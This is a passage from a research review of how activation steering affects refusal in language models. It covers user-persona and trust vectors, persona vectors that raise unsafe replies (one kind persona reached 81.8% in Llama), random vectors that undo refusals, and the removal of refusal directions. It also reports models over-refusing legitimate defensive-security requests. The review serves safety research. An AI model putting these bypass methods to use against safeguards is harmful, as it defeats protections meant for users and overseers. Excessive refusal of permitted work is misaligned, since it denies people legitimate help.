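Two vectors can also have similar effects despite low cosine similarity. In *TRUSTMI*, the vectors for the user's message and the vectors for the reply changed how trusting replies were to a similar degree, but their cosines ranged from only −0.06 to 0.17. Noisy training can't fully explain this, because new vectors trained for Qwen 3.5 9B on Chinese, Spanish and French translations of the conversations had cosines of 0.56 to 0.64 with one another and with the English ones. So vectors with much the same effect can be nearly perpendicular because they act on different parts of the conversation. The refusal direction comes from tokens after the user's instruction, whereas the trust vectors act on the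 user's message.

Refusal vectors can also point in different directions and have similar effects. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares refusal vectors made for two small models, using one method that averages activations and two that learn from example replies. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the vectors worked through largely the same connections inside the model. The connections that carried one vector's effect could also carry most of another's, while random sets of twice as many connections carried less than a tenth of it. Wang and colleagues report that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well. A vector can therefore be nearly perpendicular to one refusal direction and close to another.

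Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, because a model's later layers ignore many directions, and adding an ignored direction to a vector doesn't change the output. A steering effect therefore can't show that one particular direction represents a concept. The algebra holds when the steering is weak. The experiments are less persuasive, because they treat two vectors as equivalent if the steered outputs get similar scores. In one case the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, meaning they pointed partly in opposite directions, and they could have scored alike because neither had much effect.

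The cosine test has a more basic limit. It compares directions only where the trust vector is added, so it can't detect changes in the later activations that produce refusals. If a change in trust alters refusal, it must alter those activations at some point. The researchers could instead steer the user's message and measure how far the activations at the end of the prompt move along the refusal direction. They could also compare the trust vectors with the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, since trust would more naturally affect refusal through that direction if the model represented a trusted user's request as less harmful.

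Lasnier and colleagues compared behaviour as well as geometry by steering with the refusal and sycophancy directions themselves. Neither reproduced the effects of the trust vectors, but the comparison was uneven. At full strength, the refusal direction cut Qwen 3.5 9B's score on harmless tasks from 68.6% to 27.4% with one sign and 4.8% with the other, so it mostly stopped the agent from working. Weaker steering would have been more informative. The sycophancy direction changed most scores by less than 5 points, but the researchers added it in only one layer, while the trust vectors acted in all of them. A trust vector was also much weaker in one layer, where a strength of −2 lowered OLMo 3 7B's score on harmful tasks by 3.2 points, compared with 6.7 in all layers. Sycophancy could therefore still be part of the explanation.

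### Expertise

The vectors for trust in a user's ability capture the difference between relying on a user's claim and not relying on it. The two halves of each training pair contain the same words from the user, including any claim to be an expert, and differ only in the assistant's reply. The pairs therefore can't isolate a belief that the user is an expert. If a user says they are a beginner, a more trusting model should believe them and treat them as less expert.

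Expertise is also a small part of the data. Three of the nine families of scenarios concern ability, and only one of those is about a role, licence or level of experience the user claims. The other two involve a step the user reports having completed and information the user passes on, such as a measurement. The researchers trained on all nine families together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect on refusal comes from ability.

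Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built the closest thing to an "expert user" vector in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They averaged the activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences typical of a novice. To test the vector, they asked models questions from 20 occupations and measured the answers' reading level by word length, sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. Adding the vector made the answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier.

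The vector also changed hiring decisions, where the text described a job applicant rather than the user. Gemma 2 2B recommended hiring 50% of applicants without steering, 75% with the vector added and 25% with it subtracted. The direction may therefore represent the competence of whoever the text describes. Subtracting the vector cut Llama 3 8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%, yet without steering, the applicants it rejected often lay further along the expertise direction than those it accepted. Steering along a direction can therefore change a decision that doesn't normally depend on that direction, at least not in the expected way, so experiments on refusal could be misleading for the same reason.

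Fuentes and Mueller did not measure refusal, and no one appears to have published an experiment that steers a model's belief about its user's expertise and counts refusals. The direction of the effect is hard to guess, because a model might assume that an expert has a legitimate reason for asking, or that an expert could do more damage with the answer.

In Fuentes and Mueller's experiments, a sentence giving the user's profession changed the models' representation of the user, although the models could not verify it. For nearly all 20 occupations, the sentence moved the activations further along the expertise direction when the profession matched the question than when it did not.

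A professional claim doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made during a competition in defending computer networks against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned an authorised role or setting, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned such a role or setting and 28.7% of those that didn't.

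Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same gap. To address this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote requests to remove the role but keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting the refused requests. If they left the answered ones unchanged, the rate could only fall, and some refusals might have disappeared even if the models had received the original wording again. Judging from the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, the sample also included only about 140 requests that mentioned a role or setting, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 requests.

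Their measurements are also crude. Phrases such as "our network" counted as a sign of authorisation, although they are weak evidence of the user's profession. The program that detected refusals searched for set phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm. In a sample of 200 replies, it counted 50% as refusals, while people counted 35%. The direction of the result is plausible, because people who want to get around a model's safety training often claim to be security researchers, and a model may have learned to be wary of the claim. But these requests show only that stating a role did not reliably reduce refusals, and they are much weaker evidence that it increased them.

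## Equal-strength comparisons and meaningless vectors

Two doubts apply to every result so far. Steering may beat a prompt only because the researchers applied it more strongly, and a vector for a user trait may change refusal only because any vector of that length would. The experiments on user personas did little to settle either doubt, but studies of other kinds of steering have tested both.

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with steering and tried to match the two for strength. The study changed the assistant's persona rather than the user's, so its results help compare the methods but give no information about a model's beliefs about its user.

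### Prompting and steering in four models

The personas came from the Big Five, five traits that psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten of the 25 personas were high or low in one trait, 14 combined several traits, and one was neutral. For prompting, Li and colleagues wrote a system prompt of about 50 words that told the model what sort of person it was, for example careless and impulsive. A second version added five harmless sample conversations in character. For steering, they used contrastive activation addition with 200 pairs of sentences per trait, scaled each vector to a length of 1 and added it in eight layers. For personas with several traits, they summed the traits' vectors.

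Each model received about 380 harmful requests on subjects from medicine to violence. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over the 24 personas except in the neutral column. This percentage differs slightly from the response rate because an answer with nothing harmful in it counts as safe.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with sample conversations | Steering |
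|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Steering produced more unsafe replies than the persona prompt in only one of the four models. In the other three, the prompt produced more, by 16 to 25 points.

Li and colleagues take the low, even rates of unsafe replies in Gemma and the larger Qwen as a sign that these models' safety mechanisms withstand this kind of edit. A simpler explanation is that the vectors had almost no effect. Gemma gave unsafe replies 10.8% of the time with steering and 10.7% with a neutral prompt, and all 24 steered personas fell between 9.5% and 11.7%. The researchers used vectors of the same length in every model, and a vector of length 1 is a small change if a model's activations are large. They tested only Llama to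 see whether steering expressed the personas as strongly as the prompt did, so the results from the other three models don't show that prompts have a larger effect than steering at equal strength. Someone who tested one model with one coefficient could have reported that either method had the larger effect.

By contrast, some vectors clearly affected the smaller Qwen, though most others had little effect. When it was steered towards a conscientious, extraverted and disagreeable persona, 44.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 10.0% under the matching prompt.

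The strength of a prompt also depends on its form. In Gemma, adding the sample conversations cut unsafe replies from 31.6% to 2.8%, which made prompting the safer method instead of the more dangerous one. The conversations probably reduced unsafe replies by themselves. With neutral conversations and no persona, Llama's rate was 2.8%, slightly below its rate with the neutral prompt.

### A kind persona that made Llama less safe

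The most surprising result is that adding the vectors for conscientiousness and agreeableness to Llama made 81.8% of its replies unsafe, the highest rate of any steered persona. A system prompt telling the model that it was organised, thorough, sympathetic and kind led to 3.8% unsafe replies, close to the neutral rate. Li and colleagues inspected the steered replies and found them coherent and on topic, so garbled text did not mislead the classifier. For a persona low in conscientiousness, steering produced fewer unsafe replies than prompting, 29.5% compared with 41.4%.

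To check whether steering had simply been stronger than prompting, the researchers had Llama answer 50 everyday prompts in four personas, one of them neutral, using either persona prompts or steering at one of five coefficients. Another model rated how strongly each reply showed each trait, from −2 to 2. Steering matched prompting most closely at a coefficient of 1, the one they had already used, with an average gap of 0.22. They then compared unsafe replies at that setting.

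| Persona | System prompt (%) | Steering at matched strength (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.8 | 81.8 |
| "Dark Triad" (manipulative, narcissistic, callous) | 31.3 | 66.3 |
| Neutral | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The match was worst for the conscientious and agreeable persona, which matters most. Its gap was 0.41, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two non-neutral personas. The paper gives only the size of the gap, so steering may have expressed the persona more or less strongly than the prompt did. Either way, a mismatch of that size is unlikely to explain a jump of 78 points.

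A bigger limitation is that the researchers matched how strongly the persona showed in ordinary replies, not how far each method moved the activations. They report that steering moved the activations three to five times as far as the prompts did. They used a coefficient of 4 for some of these measurements, so the ratio may be smaller at a coefficient of 1. But if steering has to move the activations further to express the same amount of kindness, the extra movement has nothing to do with kindness and could affect refusal.

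Li and colleagues also steered Llama towards five of the personas with coefficients from 0.25 to 2. On average, 11% of replies were unsafe at 0.25 and 34% at 0.5, compared with 21% when the same personas were prompted. Which method produced more unsafe replies therefore depended on the coefficient, even in Llama, the only model where steering beat prompting.

The order of the personas was more stable. Those that were safest when prompted tended to be the most dangerous when steered, with a rank correlation of −0.9 at the two lowest coefficients, where −1 would be a complete reversal. The researchers conclude that overly strong steering doesn't cause the reversal. But with only five personas, 10 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so chance would produce one about 8% of the time, not the reported 3.7%. Across all 24 personas, the correlation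 was only −0.37.

### Does the refusal direction explain it?

Li and colleagues offer a partial geometric explanation. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector points slightly away from the refusal direction, so adding it should make refusal less likely regardless of what "conscientious" means. Neuroticism is the only trait whose vector points towards refusal. The table lists these cosine similarities and the rates of unsafe replies for the ten single-trait personas. Without a vector, 3.8% of Llama's replies were unsafe.

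| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Vector added (%) | Vector subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0 | 40.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Neuroticism | 0.079 | 8.7 | 62.5 |

The explanation roughly predicts which edits produce more unsafe replies. The five edits that pushed away from refusal gave 68% unsafe replies on average, and the five that pushed towards it gave 37%. But if the explanation were complete, pushing towards refusal would have kept the rate at or below 3.8%, and all five of those edits raised it. About half of the increase seen when pushing away from refusal therefore also occurred when pushing towards it.

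Combinations of traits fit even worse. Subtracting conscientiousness and adding neuroticism both push towards refusal, and separately they gave 29.5% and 8.7% unsafe replies. Together, in a persona the researchers call "Anxious Impulsive", they gave 73.8%. The combined vector is longer than either of its parts, and length seems to have mattered more than direction here.

We would expect this pattern if any large enough steering vector interfered with refusal in Llama, and the vector's direction only adjusted the amount. The kind persona's result would then seem less paradoxical, because the persona combined two vectors that already gave more than 70% each, and its rate was less than a percentage point above that of high openness, a trait with no obvious connection to safety. *Persona Non Grata* includes no random vectors of the same length, which would have tested this explanation directly.

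### Two reasoning models

Reasoning before answering might allow a model to detect that something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues tested ten of the personas on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 21.5% of replies were unsafe with system prompts and 22.4% with steering. For QwQ, the rates were 23.3% and 9.3%. Steering did not produce clearly more unsafe replies than system prompts in either model, even though the researchers had raised the coefficient to 4.

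In DeepSeek's model, the conscientious and agreeable persona again stood out, with 60.0% unsafe replies under steering, compared with 9.4% for the careless persona and 28.8% for the neutral one. The researchers attribute the high neutral rate to the larger coefficient. But a neutral persona has no high or low trait, so by their formula it should have received no vector. In that case, 28.8% would be the model's ordinary rate, and the other nine personas, which averaged 21.7%, would have made the model slightly safer overall. The conscientious and agreeable persona's rate would be unusually high either way, since with 160 requests it is about six standard errors above the neutral rate.

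A smaller test with a coefficient of 1 gave 51.2% for the kind persona and 33.8% for the careless one. With 80 requests per persona, that difference is a little over two standard errors. The requests came from only four of the eight subject areas, so these rates aren't comparable with those at the higher coefficient.

QwQ's rate was much the same for every steered persona as for the neutral one. Its reasoning contained more mentions of rules and more reversals than that of DeepSeek's model, even though DeepSeek's model reasoned at greater length. Li and colleagues counted these mentions and reversals by matching phrases, and they treat the result as something to investigate in later work.

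In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that reasoning can make steering less effective. They steered a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model against refusal, and this worked less often when they kept the model's original reasoning than when they removed it. That protection depends on the model having reasoned before it was steered. Li and colleagues steered while the models were reasoning, so steering could have changed the reasoning itself. Lasnier and colleagues' trust vectors also reduced refusals in Qwen 3.5 9B even with reasoning switched on.

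### Random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured how meaningless vectors affect refusal. They drew 1,000 random directions for each of several models and scaled them to half or three-quarters of the average length of the activations in the middle layer. Unlike a fixed length of 1, this scaling makes steering strength comparable across models. At these strengths the models kept nearly all of their general ability. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, lost less than 1% on a standard knowledge test.

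Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B refused all 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. When steered with a random vector, Llama gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8% of the time. Another model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe, so broken text doesn't inflate these rates. People who checked the replies it marked as harmful agreed with 94% of those judgments.

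Korznikov and colleagues report that random vectors produced harmful answers to between 1% and 13% of requests across models and prompts. A later comparison in their paper implies a rate of about 25% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the range understates how fragile refusal can be in at least one large model. The rate also varied by subject. In the smaller Llama, it was 13% for requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% for those about sexual content.

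The effect depends on the layer and the steering strength. In tests with a single request, random vectors had the largest effect in the early and middle layers, and Llama's rate rose to 18% at the greatest strength. Falcon 3 7B's rate peaked at 3% at a lower strength, and the model became incoherent as the strength increased further. Researchers searching for a persona vector's best layer and coefficient should therefore run the same search with random vectors.

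### Vectors with harmless meanings

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into directions that people can often interpret, such as one for programming or a particular language. The average rate was again 4.6%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because they applied the features at a later layer, where random vectors usually had less effect. On a single request with matched settings, the rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with features than with random vectors.

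Averages hide large differences between features. The one that undid the most refusals represented something harmless, and the paper puts its total at 35 of the 100 requests in one place and 49 in another. Luck can't account for that. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance on every request, the standard deviation would be

√(100 × 0.046 × 0.954) ≈ 2.1 requests

and hardly any feature would exceed 12. Yet a feature that worked on one request often failed on others, even in the same category, so nobody could have predicted its effect from its meaning.

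The features that undid refusals had cosine similarities near zero with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues infer that steering disrupts how the model arrives at a refusal and doesn't just subtract the refusal direction. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a study of six models, reports that vectors made by contrastive activation addition changed safety more when they overlapped more with the refusal direction. The findings could both be right, because vectors averaged from contrasting answers can pick up a tendency to accept or decline, while a random direction almost never lines up with refusal. The six-model study also found that steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its unsafe replies from 4% to 42%, far more than random vectors achieved in models of similar or smaller size.

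*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. One made models more compliant, cutting Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. It was built from 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying openings. The other made models answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81% in Gemma and from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B. Both vectors also made harmful replies more common on average across three models, even when the harmful requests were undisguised.

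The compliance vector is by construction a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its side effect is no surprise. The JSON vector is more informative because formatting has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues also applied it carefully, with a separate coefficient for each token:

h′ = h + (z − h·u)u

Here *u* is the JSON direction with length 1, *h·u* is how far the activation already lies along it, and *z* is the average of *h·u* for prompts that ask for JSON. If that average is 5, a token at 2 is moved by 3 and a token at 6 is moved by −1. Every token ends up at the average along this direction, so none can overshoot it as they could with a fixed coefficient, but steering still made the model less safe.

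Their explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A vector that favours a structured or agreeable opening makes the reply less likely to start with "I can't", and the model then continues from the opening it has produced. They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. The effect on openings is a particular concern for user-persona vectors built from yes-or-no questions, like those in Llama 2, because a push towards "yes" could change how replies open without changing the model's representation of its user.

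*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that the harm to safety comes from a component of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect, and that an optimisation procedure can remove this component while keeping the intended effect and limiting false refusals. Applying the procedure to a user-persona vector would help test whether the model's representation of its user caused the change in refusal. If the modified vector still changed the model's answers about its user but no longer changed refusal, that representation would not have caused the original change.

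### How large an effect has to be

Random vectors have a spread of effects, so the fair test is a ranking. Suppose researchers try *n* random vectors of the same length, in the same layers and on the same requests, and *k* of them change refusal at least as much as the persona vector. If the persona vector were just another random one, it would rank that high with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 1)

Holmov and colleagues compared their intent edit with three random vectors. A fourth random vector would beat those three by luck one time in four, so even if the edit beat them all, the evidence for it is its 25-point lead rather than its rank. With 99 random vectors, the chance of beating them all by luck would be one in 100.

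When an experiment lacks enough controls of its own, published results for random vectors can serve as a rough threshold. On requests that a model nearly always refuses, random vectors generally raised the response rate by up to 13 percentage points, and by about 25 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A user-persona vector should clearly exceed 13 points in a small model, or 25 in a large Llama, before any of its effect is attributed to its meaning. The intent edit exceeds the threshold, with a rise of 36 points in an 8-billion-parameter model.

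The threshold doesn't carry over to requests that a model often answers anyway, because steering of the same strength changes borderline decisions more easily than firm ones. Odds, the chance of an answer divided by the chance of a refusal, allow a fairer comparison. In Holmov and colleagues' experiment, random vectors raised the response rate from 2% to 13%, which multiplied the odds by 7, while the intent edit multiplied them by 30. In Llama 2, subtracting the selfish vector raised the rate from 39% to 53%, which multiplied the odds by 1.8, while adding the coffee vector multiplied them by 1.3. The intent edit therefore multiplied the odds by about four times as much as its control did, and the selfish edit by only 1.4 times as much. The selfish edit's advantage is too small to show, on that comparison alone, that the meaning of "selfish" mattered.

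Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting the same vector gives better evidence. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so on average they have the same effect. A large gap between adding and subtracting a vector is therefore hard to attribute to general disturbance. In Llama 2, the selfish vector's gap was six times the coffee vector's, but the coffee vector's large gap in Gemma 7B is a reason for caution.

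By these standards, most of the trust results remain uncertain, because Lasnier and colleagues used no random vectors and the average drop in refusal was below the threshold in five of their six models. The result for Llama 3.1 70B is more convincing, because steering toward trust lowered its refusals by well over the threshold and steering toward distrust raised them. There is no comparable threshold for edits that increase refusal, because Korznikov and colleagues started from requests that the models always refused, so their random vectors could only lower refusal.

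If a persona vector has a larger effect than random vectors, its direction matters, but this doesn't show that a belief about the user is responsible. The self-awareness vector added 38 points and had nothing to do with the user. Researchers therefore also need controls built the same way as the persona vector but from irrelevant traits, as with the preference for coffee and the gender edit. Testing dozens of such traits instead of one would show how much of an effect comes from the way the vectors are made.

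## Why steering can move refusal further than a stated claim

In Llama 2, steering was more effective than stated claims only at lowering refusal, so an explanation has to cover both what steering does and what stated claims fail to do. Most of the evidence is indirect because Ghandeharioun and colleagues appear to have run the only published experiment comparing the two methods on user personas.

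A stated claim may have little effect because the model discounts what users say about themselves, or because the claim's wording itself provokes refusals. Steering may have a large effect because it acts on refusal directly, or because it disrupts the model so much that the model fails to refuse. More than one of these explanations can be true. The last column of the table covers the case where a claim and a vector have made the model equally sure that its user is benign.

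| Explanation | Prediction | Refusal after an equal change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| The model discounts claims | Self-praise does little, while admitting to bad character does a lot | The same for both |
| The wording provokes refusals | Some claims raise refusal even though they say nothing bad about the user | Higher after the claim |
| Steering acts on refusal directly | Refusal can change while the belief stays the same | Lower after steering |
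| Steering disrupts refusal | Adding and subtracting a vector both weaken refusal | Lower after steering |

### Discounting what users say about themselves

People who mean well may say so, but so may people who want to get past a refusal. How far a claim should change a belief depends on how much more often one group makes it than the other. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after the claim = odds before × (how often benign users make it ÷ how often hostile users make it)

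As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after reading a request, a model assigns a 50% probability to its user being benign, which is odds of 1. If benign users are 1.2 times as likely as hostile ones to call themselves altruistic, the claim raises the odds to 1.2 and the probability to 1.2/2.2, or 55%. But benign users may rarely feel a need to say they are altruistic. If they are only half as likely as hostile users to say so, the claim lowers the odds to 0.5 and the probability to 33%.

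An admission of bad character is different because hostile users gain nothing by inventing one, and benign users seldom have a reason to make one. If such an admission is ten times as likely to come from a hostile user as from a benign one, it lowers the chance that the user is benign from 50% to 9%.

Steering changes the model's conclusion about the user directly, without the model having to infer who would make such a claim. The change is the same size whatever the user has written. A shift of +2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

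| Intervention (invented numbers) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the user is benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Self-praise, slightly likelier from benign users | 1.2 | 55% |
| Self-praise, half as likely from benign users | 0.5 | 33% |
| Admission of bad character | 0.1 | 9% |
| Steering by +2 in log-odds | 7.4 | 88% |
| Steering by −2 in log-odds | 0.14 | 12% |

In this example, text can make the user look as hostile as steering can, but not nearly as benign. The stated claims in Llama 2 followed this pattern. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculated about a similar reason, that the model discounts good traits that users claim for themselves more than bad ones.

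The discount looks severe because their claims are so long. If each of 100 sentences were separate evidence worth a factor of 1.2, together they would raise the odds to about 80 million to one. But someone prepared to write one such sentence could easily write a hundred, so a sensible reader would treat the list as closer to one claim than to a hundred.

Two other results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. Written instructions to refuse lowered Llama 2's response rate, but instructions to comply had no effect. Neither instruction described the user, so the model had no self-description to discount. Safety training may make it easier for text to increase refusal than to reduce it, which would produce the same asymmetry in the effects of claims about the user's character.

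Adding the vectors for good traits left the response rate almost unchanged, although it should have lowered refusal if steering changes the model's belief about its user. The probability that the model assigns to a benign user may already have been too high to rise much. Holmov and colleagues decoded the default user from three newer models and found it benign with a probability of 0.98. A shift of +2 in log-odds raises that probability only to 0.997, while a shift of −2 lowers it to 0.87. But a harmful request has presumably already lowered the probability, so there was probably some room to raise it, and subtracting the selfish vector did raise the response rate. Discounting therefore explains the weak effect of stated claims better than it explains why only some of the vectors worked.

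### A formula that combines prompting and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompting and steering as two ways to change the same belief. On their account, examples in the prompt are evidence, while steering changes the *prior*, which is what the model believed before it saw the evidence. The two effects add in log-odds:

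log-odds = b + am + γNʳ

Here *b* is the model's initial leaning, *m* is the steering strength, and *a* sets how much each unit of strength counts. *N* is the number of examples, and γ sets their weight. The exponent *r* is below 1, so each further example counts for less than the one before. If *r* were 0.5, 100 examples would count only ten times as much as one.

The researchers tested the formula on the assistant persona. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say a given statement, and measured how often its yes-or-no answers matched those of a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, already answered in character. The persona's answer was "no" to half of the questions, so a vector that only pushed the model towards "yes" would not have raised the overall score. The yes-or-no test of Llama 2's beliefs about its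 user was not balanced in this way.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's answers at some steering strengths, then used it to predict the answers at others. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, and about as highly for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. The formula also predicted how many examples would make a persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 in the smaller Llama. These correlations overstate the support for this exact formula, because the answers often rose from near 0% to near 100%, and many S-shaped curves would fit that rise closely. Steering had no clear effect in at least one other model, Phi-4-mini.

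The experiment did not measure refusal or beliefs about users. Its only task without a persona was labelling the sentiment of financial news under swapped labels. The evidence in the prompt was also harder to doubt than a user's claim, because the examples showed the assistant's behaviour directly, while users can describe themselves falsely. Every example in the main experiments supported the target persona, so they did not test whether the model would give less weight to a suspicious one. The results support the idea that text and steering add in log-odds, but they don't show how much a user's self-description adds.

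They also don't show that steering changes a prior in particular. A fixed amount added to the log-odds could equally represent one more piece of evidence that is always present. The useful prediction for refusal is that steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the user says.

If that carries over to user personas, the effects of a claim and a vector should add in log-odds. In the invented example, self-praise multiplied the odds that the user is benign by 1.2, which raised the chance from 50% to 55%. Combined with steering by +2, the same self-praise would raise the chance only from 88% to 90%. The claim would seem to have lost most of its effect, although it would add the same amount to the log-odds. Researchers could test this by combining several claims with several coefficients and comparing log-odds instead of percentages.

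### Matching the change in belief

The most direct test of discounting is to make the two methods equally convincing and then compare refusal:

1. Place a claim before a harmful request, ask the model about its user's intent, and record how much the claim changes the log-odds of "benign".
2. Remove the claim and adjust the coefficient until steering changes the same answers by the same amount.
3. Compare refusals on the same requests under the two conditions.

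If steering lowers refusal further only because the model doesn't fully believe stated claims, steering and a claim should produce equal refusal when the model's measured belief about the user is the same. If steering still lowers refusal further, either the vector affects something besides that belief or the claim's wording limits the claim's effect.

Holmov and colleagues' method suits this test because it provides both the questions about the user and a way to edit the answers. The test should measure the model's answers rather than rely on a probe that reads the edited direction in the edited layer, because adding a vector automatically changes the probe's reading, even if the edit doesn't affect the rest of the model.

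Matching only one claim to one steering coefficient would also be a weak test. A claim that raises the model's estimate that the user is benign by 5 percentage points might change refusal too little to detect with 100 requests. A better test would use many claims, including admissions of bad character, and a range of coefficients, then plot refusal against the measured belief. If discounting explains the difference, the points for claims and for steering should fall on one curve.

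A second test would vary the size of the discount using the vectors that Lasnier and colleagues trained, which alter how much a model relies on claims it can't verify. Steering towards trust should make self-praise lower refusal more and an admission of bad character *raise* refusal more, because the model would rely more on both claims. A vector that only made the model more compliant would lower refusal after both. Comparing the two kinds of claim would therefore show whether the trust vectors change how much the model relies on what users say about themselves or only how readily it complies.

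### When the wording causes the refusal

A claim also adds words to the prompt, which can change how the model interprets the request. In *Who's Asking? Evaluating LLM Robustness to Inquiry Personas in Factual Question Answering* (2025), which is separate from the similarly titled Llama 2 study, a model correctly answered a factual question about Parkinson's disease when the prompt included no information about the user. When the prompt described the user as retired, the model treated the question as a request for medical advice and refused. The researchers counted 868 cases in which a model claimed not to know the answer to a question it had answered without a persona.

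Discounting does not obviously explain this, because being retired is not evidence of bad intent. The accuracy figures also fit poorly with a model that only guards against hostile users, since two models scored lowest for a credulous user, who poses no threat. On a set of short factual questions, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 1.7% correctly for the credulous user, 4.7% for a sceptical one and 3.6% for one labelled an adversary. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5.4% for the credulous user and 10.0% for the adversary, which was among its highest scores. These are old models, and a low score can reflect wrong answers as well as refusals.

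The results for the male persona suggest that the wording also caused refusals in Llama 2. If so, it could have hidden a real effect of the claims about good character. Professing altruism might have made the user seem kinder but the prompt stranger, so that the two effects cancelled. Length alone did not cause refusals, so this explanation depends on what was odd about each list.

Researchers could separate the effect of a claim's wording from the effect of its evidence about the user by attributing the same trait to someone else. "My neighbour is selfish" keeps the loaded word but gives little information about the user. If it raised refusal as much as "I am selfish", the wording would be responsible. The discounting account predicts that the sentence about the neighbour would have almost no effect.

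Claims could also move refusal less than steering does because models represent stated traits differently from inferred ones. Holmov and colleagues found only partial overlap between the two. A vector built from inferred traits might affect parts of the model that a self-description doesn't. This can't explain the results in Llama 2, where the claims and the vectors came from the same sentences, but it could matter for the intent edit in Llama 3.1 8B. A fair test would compare users who state a trait with users who show it over several turns without naming it, after checking that the model's confidence in the trait is equal in both groups.

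### Vectors that act on refusal without changing the belief

The selfish vector in Llama 2 pointed in nearly the same direction as a refusal vector, so it may have changed refusal directly rather than through a belief about the user. Three studies from 2026 suggest how this could happen. Two, by Joad and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, steer refusal itself. The third, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steers the assistant's own persona. None tests how a user persona affects refusal.

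Adding any of the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues studied had much the same effect, but removing a direction affected some kinds of refusal more than others. Removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped models from refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

A user-persona vector that overlapped with any of these directions might affect refusal through the same mechanism. It would then raise refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, as the selfish vector seemed to do in Llama 2. The removal result also suggests removing the user-intent direction to test whether the model normally uses it, since adding a vector only shows what the model can be made to do. If the model still refused friendly and hostile users at different rates after the removal, something other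 than that direction would have to be causing the difference.

Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector produces its effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They focused on *attention*, the mechanism by which a model chooses which earlier tokens to draw on and takes information from them. They steered each model while holding either the choice of tokens or the information at its unsteered values. Fixing the choice of tokens reduced the effect of steering by about 9% on average, while fixing the information reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore worked mostly by changing what information the model took from earlier tokens, rather than which tokens it drew on.

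Part of that change depends only on the vector. Each attention component converts the vector into its own fixed direction, and the prompt affects only the size of the result. When Cheng and colleagues translated these directions into words, one component in Gemma 2 2B gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". They got such words even from a vector whose direct translation had no recognisable meaning.

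A stated claim can only influence how the model processes the request and writes the reply through attention, perhaps from hundreds of tokens away. Ghandeharioun and colleagues added their vectors at every position, so the edit applied directly to each token. This would give steering an advantage even if the claim and the vector conveyed the same information. To remove the advantage, researchers could put a neutral sentence where the claim would go and steer only the tokens of that sentence. Steering would then also have to affect the reply through attention.

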